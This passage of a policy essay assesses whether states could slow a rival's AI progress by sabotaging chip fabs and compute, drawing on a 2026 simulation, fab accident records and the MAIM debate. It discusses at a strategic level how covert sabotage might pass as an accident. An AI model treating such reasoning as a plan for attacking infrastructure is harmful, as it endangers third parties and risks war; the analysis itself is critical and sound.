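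The argument explains a motive better than it predicts an action. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that political considerations will dominate any Chinese decision about Taiwan. They list several reasons for Beijing to wait, including a fragile economy, doubts about its army's readiness after corruption scandals, and the possibility that its leaders think talk of human-level AI is overblown. The motive also depends on US export controls. Each relaxation gives China more to lose, and the Trump administration had already relaxed some when they wrote.

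A war over Taiwan would stop the supply of chips, but it would be open military action that nobody would mistake for an accident, so it is a separate case from the covert sabotage in MAIM.

### A simulation of attacks on compute

A simulation published in 2026 estimated how much delay attacks on AI compute would cause by comparing two futures for the United States and China, one with an attack and one without.

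The simulation starts with a target for effective compute, which is the quantity of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm needs half the computing for the same result, effective compute doubles. There are two targets, one for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and one for superintelligence. The author then projects how much compute each country would have without an attack:

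- World growth comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean.
- Each country's share comes mainly from Epoch AI's data, with a separate estimate of about 14% of world compute for China. The author lowers this to 9% by the date of the attack, on the assumption that export controls tighten.
- The growth of algorithms comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, in which more compute leads to faster progress in software.

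The last step removes some of the compute and measures how much later each country reaches the target.

| What the attack removes | Effect on the date of the target |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of installed compute | very little |
| chip supply only | a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in the race |
| both | about the same peak, with the effect lasting longer |
| both, and then 90% of all new compute every month | much the largest |

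The delay in the first row is small because the simulation measures it at the target, which may be years away. Losing 90% of the chips sets the stock back by 30 months on the day, but new chips have replaced most of the loss by the time the target is reached. Halting supply removes those replacements.

Interrupting chip supply delays a project less as it nears its target, because more of the chips it needs are already running. A stoppage at the fab wouldn't delay a project that could finish with the chips due to arrive in the next three months.

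In every scenario, an attack in the last year of development delayed superintelligence by at most three years. Across all attack dates, the paper suggests a delay of about one to five years, and it concludes that attacks on compute can delay a determined rival but not stop it.

### Pooling the chips that survive

In a version where the attacked country responds, its government takes nine-tenths of the country's surviving compute, and of everything installed later, and gives it to the leading developer for research. The share of that developer's frontier compute used to serve customers falls from 37% to about 9%. This response nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and supply. When the attack hits supply alone, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

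A government could offset a halt in chip supply for a time by giving its leading developer a larger share of the country's compute. Suppose the developer normally has 20% and the government raises this to 90%. The developer then has more compute than it would have had without the halt, as long as the country still has more than 22% of the compute it would otherwise have had (20 ÷ 90). With installed compute otherwise doubling every nine months, a complete halt in new chips would take about 20 months to bring the country down to that level.

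This is probably the most important result in the simulation, but it may attribute too much to the attack. A government worried enough about a rival could pool its chips without being attacked. If it would have done so anyway, the pooling isn't a response to the outage and offsets none of the delay. The author replies that an attack makes pooling much more likely. That seems right, though a government would have less reason to seize private computers after a covert outage that everyone took for an accident than after a missile strike.

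The simulation's other assumptions affect the estimated delay in different directions. The three-year limit depends on AI research speeding itself up, so that better algorithms soon make up for missing chips. If software improves more slowly, the same loss of chips would cause a longer delay than simulated. The author also assumes that the victim keeps paying for new data centers at the planned rate, but admits that investors and insurers might not want to, which would also make the real delay longer. The assumption about how long chip supply would stay down probably makes the simulated delay too long.

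### How long supply would stay down

The simulation assumes that an attack on the leading chip and packaging plants would remove more than 90% of new compute "for years". This depends on both how concentrated production is in those plants and how long it would take to recover.

A 90% loss of AI processors is plausible at first, given TSMC's share of their production and packaging, but it becomes less plausible with time. AI took only about an eighth of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, and South Korea had almost a third of the capacity below 10nm in 2022. Plants outside Taiwan might therefore make a good share of the missing processors once AI companies had outbid other buyers and adapted their designs. This comparison is loose because AI's share has grown since 2025, some of the Korean capacity is a generation or more behind, and packaging would still be a problem. Even so,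 the loss probably wouldn't stay above 90% for three years.

The word "years" is harder to defend because it fits only if nearly all the plants are beyond repair, and no accident or earthquake described so far damaged a fab that badly. The table uses the nine-month doubling time to show how much depends on this. In each row, 90% of new AI chips stop reaching data centers, and the remaining 10% of supply keeps growing as before.

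| Supply missing for | What it would take | Delay when supply returns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | nearly all plants damaged about as badly as Naka in 2011, and all repairable | about 5 months |
| 18 months | a mixture of repaired, converted and new plants | about 15 months |
| 36 months | nearly all plants destroyed, then rebuilt at Taiwan's usual speed | about 24 months |

The delay in the first row is just under Delaney's six-month threshold, and the delay in the last row is four times as long as the threshold. The simulation doesn't model repair, so its results for supply attacks are best read as a case of total loss. An analyst who expects most plants to be repairable should expect much shorter delays. But the accident record includes no deliberate attacks, and an attacker who struck damaged plants again would prevent the kind of repairs that let Naka and TSMC recover so quickly.

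### Would anyone take it for an accident?

Covert sabotage of a chip plant is a narrower idea than any of the simulated attacks. It can work only if the outage passes as an accident, lasts long enough to matter, and hurts the rival more than it hurts the attacker and everyone else, and if the attacker can repeat it.

In two of the outages described earlier, people asked whether there had been an attack. The first was TSMC's virus outbreak of August 2018, when rumours of a cyberattack spread over the weekend. *Virus not result of deliberate attack* (Chang and Hsu, 2018) reports that on the Monday Wei, the chief executive, ruled out both a hacker and an employee with a grudge, and called the outbreak a "mistake by TSMC itself".

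The virus that infected TSMC's fabs was a variant of WannaCry, which the United States, Britain and Australia had all formally linked to North Korea, according to KitGuru's *TSMC reveals that it was attacked*. That link explains the headline of Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Back Online After Outbreak of Suspected North Korean Virus* (2018), but it doesn't show who brought the virus into the fabs. WannaCry had been spreading indiscriminately since May 2017, and Caixin Global lists FedEx, Renault, Russia's interior ministry and British hospitals among those it hit. It could have reached TSMC more than a year later without anyone sending it there. Nobody demanded a ransom from TSMC either.

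An accident is by far the most likely explanation. TSMC had some reason to deny an attack, because customers might worry about their designs. But blaming its own staff also made the company look bad, and TSMC repeated the explanation in its annual report, where a false statement could have had legal consequences.

The second case is the explosion at Intel's Fab 28 in October 2026, which was especially likely to arouse suspicion. Globes reports that Intel had feared a missile from Iran or Gaza might hit the plant during the war, and the Israeli prime minister was touring the city when the explosion happened. Yet The Times of Israel's *3 workers seriously hurt in apparent gas explosion at Intel plant* (2026) reported the same day that there was no apparent suspicion of an attack. According to Tom's Hardware, a police commander also saw no sign of a crime but was speaking only of "this moment".

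A statement made within hours of a fire, before anyone has examined the wreckage, is weak evidence. The preliminary inquiry is better evidence, and a day after the explosion the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reported that it had found that a piece of equipment failed. In The Times of Israel's *Second worker dies of wounds sustained in Intel plant blast* (2026), Intel said it was still cooperating with the authorities investigating the incident.

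In both cases people with access to the site named an innocent cause within about three days. But nobody can tell from the record how often sabotage passes as an accident, because any such case would be recorded as an accident.

How suspicious a government is also depends on what it already believed. Suppose, for illustration, a plant has a 0.2% chance of a serious accident in any month, and nobody can tell from the wreckage alone whether the cause was an accident or sabotage.

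| Chance that a rival would sabotage the plant that month | Chance that an outage is sabotage |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (calm times) | about 5% |
| 1% (a crisis over AI) | about 83% |

A saboteur might escape suspicion in calm times, but a state would be most tempted to act in a crisis, when nearly any outage would look deliberate even if the evidence were the same. Governments also don't need courtroom proof before they retaliate. This creates a danger for everyone else, because fabs have accidents every year, and a genuine accident during a crisis could look like an attack.

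Hiding an attack also conflicts with deterring a rival. Delaney argues that a state can reveal its limits by escalating gradually, starting with small acts that leave time to negotiate. That requires the other side to know who acted and why. If the United States believed that a chip plant had simply caught fire, it would learn nothing about China's limits and would have no reason to slow down. An outage that passes as an accident can therefore delay a project but can't deter a rival. Sabotage that is widely suspected but can't be proven has some deterrent effect, though less than an open attack, and may carry much of the same risk.

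### Long enough, and more than once

The accidents described earlier would cause delays far shorter than six months. If a plant making a tenth of the world's AI chips lost 50 days of production, world supply would fall about five days behind. Even if the plant never reopened and nobody made up its output, the stock of chips would end up about a tenth smaller than planned, a delay of only about six weeks.

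Setting the world's compute back by six months would require stopping nearly all chip production for six or seven months. Only a huge disaster, such as a major earthquake, could do that by accident, and investigators could tell whether one had happened. The first two requirements therefore conflict, because an outage large enough to matter would hardly look like an accident.

If a plant lost 50 days of production, even a project that bought all its new chips there would fall at most 50 days behind, which is less than a third of six months.

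A state might instead try to cause several small delays that add up. Suppose one company's fabs have an accident serious enough to stop a plant for weeks once every five years on average. The chance of three or more in the same year is about one in 900. After the third, and probably after the second, the company and its government would be looking for a culprit. They would also be adding checks, qualifying other plants and holding more stock, as owners did after real accidents. Within months of its 2018 mistake, TSMC introduced an automated control to prevent a repeat, and Szeho Ng, an analyst quoted by Caixin Global, expected it to spend more on security.

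Owners designed these measures after accidents, so the record doesn't prove that they would stop a determined state, but it suggests that each attack would be harder than the last. In the simulation's most effective scenario, an attacker destroys nine-tenths of all new compute every month, which could not be done covertly.

### Who else would lose chips

A leading fab serves most of an industry, so an outage at TSMC would affect phone makers, cloud companies and every AI developer that buys from it, in Europe, Japan and South Korea as well as the United States. It would also damage the economy of Taiwan, where TSMC has nearly all its plants. For an American ally that has no part in the AI race, a deliberate outage would be an attack on its own chip supply.

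The attacker may depend on the same plants as its rival. According to the simulation's author, China relies so heavily on Nvidia's processors, legally imported or smuggled, that an attack on the American supply chain would seriously damage its own plans. If two rivals get all their new chips from the same source, an outage delays both equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

The silicon shield argument requires one state to depend more than the other on the plants that stop. Suppose one state gets all its new chips from those plants, and the other gets half of its new chips elsewhere. If both stocks normally double every nine months, a one-year halt sets the first state back by 12 months and the second by about five, so the second gains about seven months on the first. Export controls make the dependence more unequal by pushing China towards domestic chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick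 say that those chips still perform worse and are difficult to make in quantity, which limits China's gain for now.

States with little AI of their own would lose the least from an interruption in chip supply. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, since it can't otherwise compete. The simulation's author makes a similar point about a third nuclear power that lacks AI infrastructure. Such a state would not care about losing compute, but it would still be hurt by the damage to the world economy, and its relations with every other chip buyer would suffer if they discovered the sabotage.

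### Escalation and the problem of timing

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that states may come to fear a rival's AI, but doubt that sabotage would be a sensible response. Their most serious worry is that it would lead to war. Delaney lists fear of escalation first among the reasons why China might not act. AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim might see an attack on it as more serious than the attacker intended. Attacking chip plants in Taiwan would also mean attacking a third party over which China and the United States could already go to war.

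Defenders can reply that strategic ideas change quickly. Delaney points out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, and that states already treat cyberattacks, unlike missile strikes, as normal. He also thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. This last reply concedes a good deal to critics, since the war they fear would already be under way.

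*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that MAIM lacks clear limits that each side could monitor, and questions whether sabotage can deny progress at all. A nuclear launch is a definite event, while computing capacity and training runs grow gradually. Delaney replies that Russia holds back when flying near NATO territory, even though nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. That is a fair reply about clear limits, but it doesn't address whether sabotage can deny progress, a doubt the simulation tends to support.

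An outage delays a project most if it comes years before the target, when most of the chips the project will use don't exist yet, but at that stage there is little evidence that the project is dangerous. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. By the time the evidence was convincing, the important chips would be in place. A fab outage also takes three to eight months to affect data centers, so if a state waited for a clear warning, the outage might take effect too late.

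A state that thinks it will have to act at some point still has some reason to act early, because chip production is gradually moving out of Taiwan. China also has political reasons for a conflict over Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, so if a long chip outage does slow American AI, the most likely cause may be a war that began over something else.

Sabotage also has easier alternatives, such as theft. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal a leading model, which would let it stay competitive without stopping anyone's work. Delaney replies that a country with much less compute might be unable to compete even with the same models. Both points seem right, which suggests that theft would ease China's fears but not remove them.

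### What a few months are worth

Defenders of sabotage can argue that a temporary delay is enough. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in 2025 that the best Chinese models trailed their American competitors by only a few months. If the lead is that small, a six-month delay to the leader could erase it. Delaney's analysis also focuses on the size of the gap, since reaching some threshold a week early doesn't make anyone supreme. On this view, even a modest delay could be decisive if it affected only one side, which a shortage at a plant that supplies both sides would not do.

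Some people instead want the delay because they think researchers need more time to make advanced AI safe. They would welcome a slowdown even if it hit every developer equally, so the shared harm of a chip outage is much less of an objection for them.

The simulation's author doubts that time gained by force would be worth much for this purpose. A country that had just been attacked would probably move its AI work into protected sites under military control and put defence ahead of safety. It might also trust the attacker less in any later negotiation. No case exists to test these predictions. An outage that everyone believed to be an accident might provoke none of these reactions, but it would give nobody a reason to use the extra months for safety research, and developers would probably spend them trying to catch up.

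How useful a delay is depends on what the two governments have ready when it comes. Delaney recommends research on verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping to an agreed limit on AI development, and considers it worthwhile whether or not one favours MAIM. If such methods existed, the governments could use even a short pause to reach an agreement that outlasted it, and they would have much less reason to cause a pause by sabotage.
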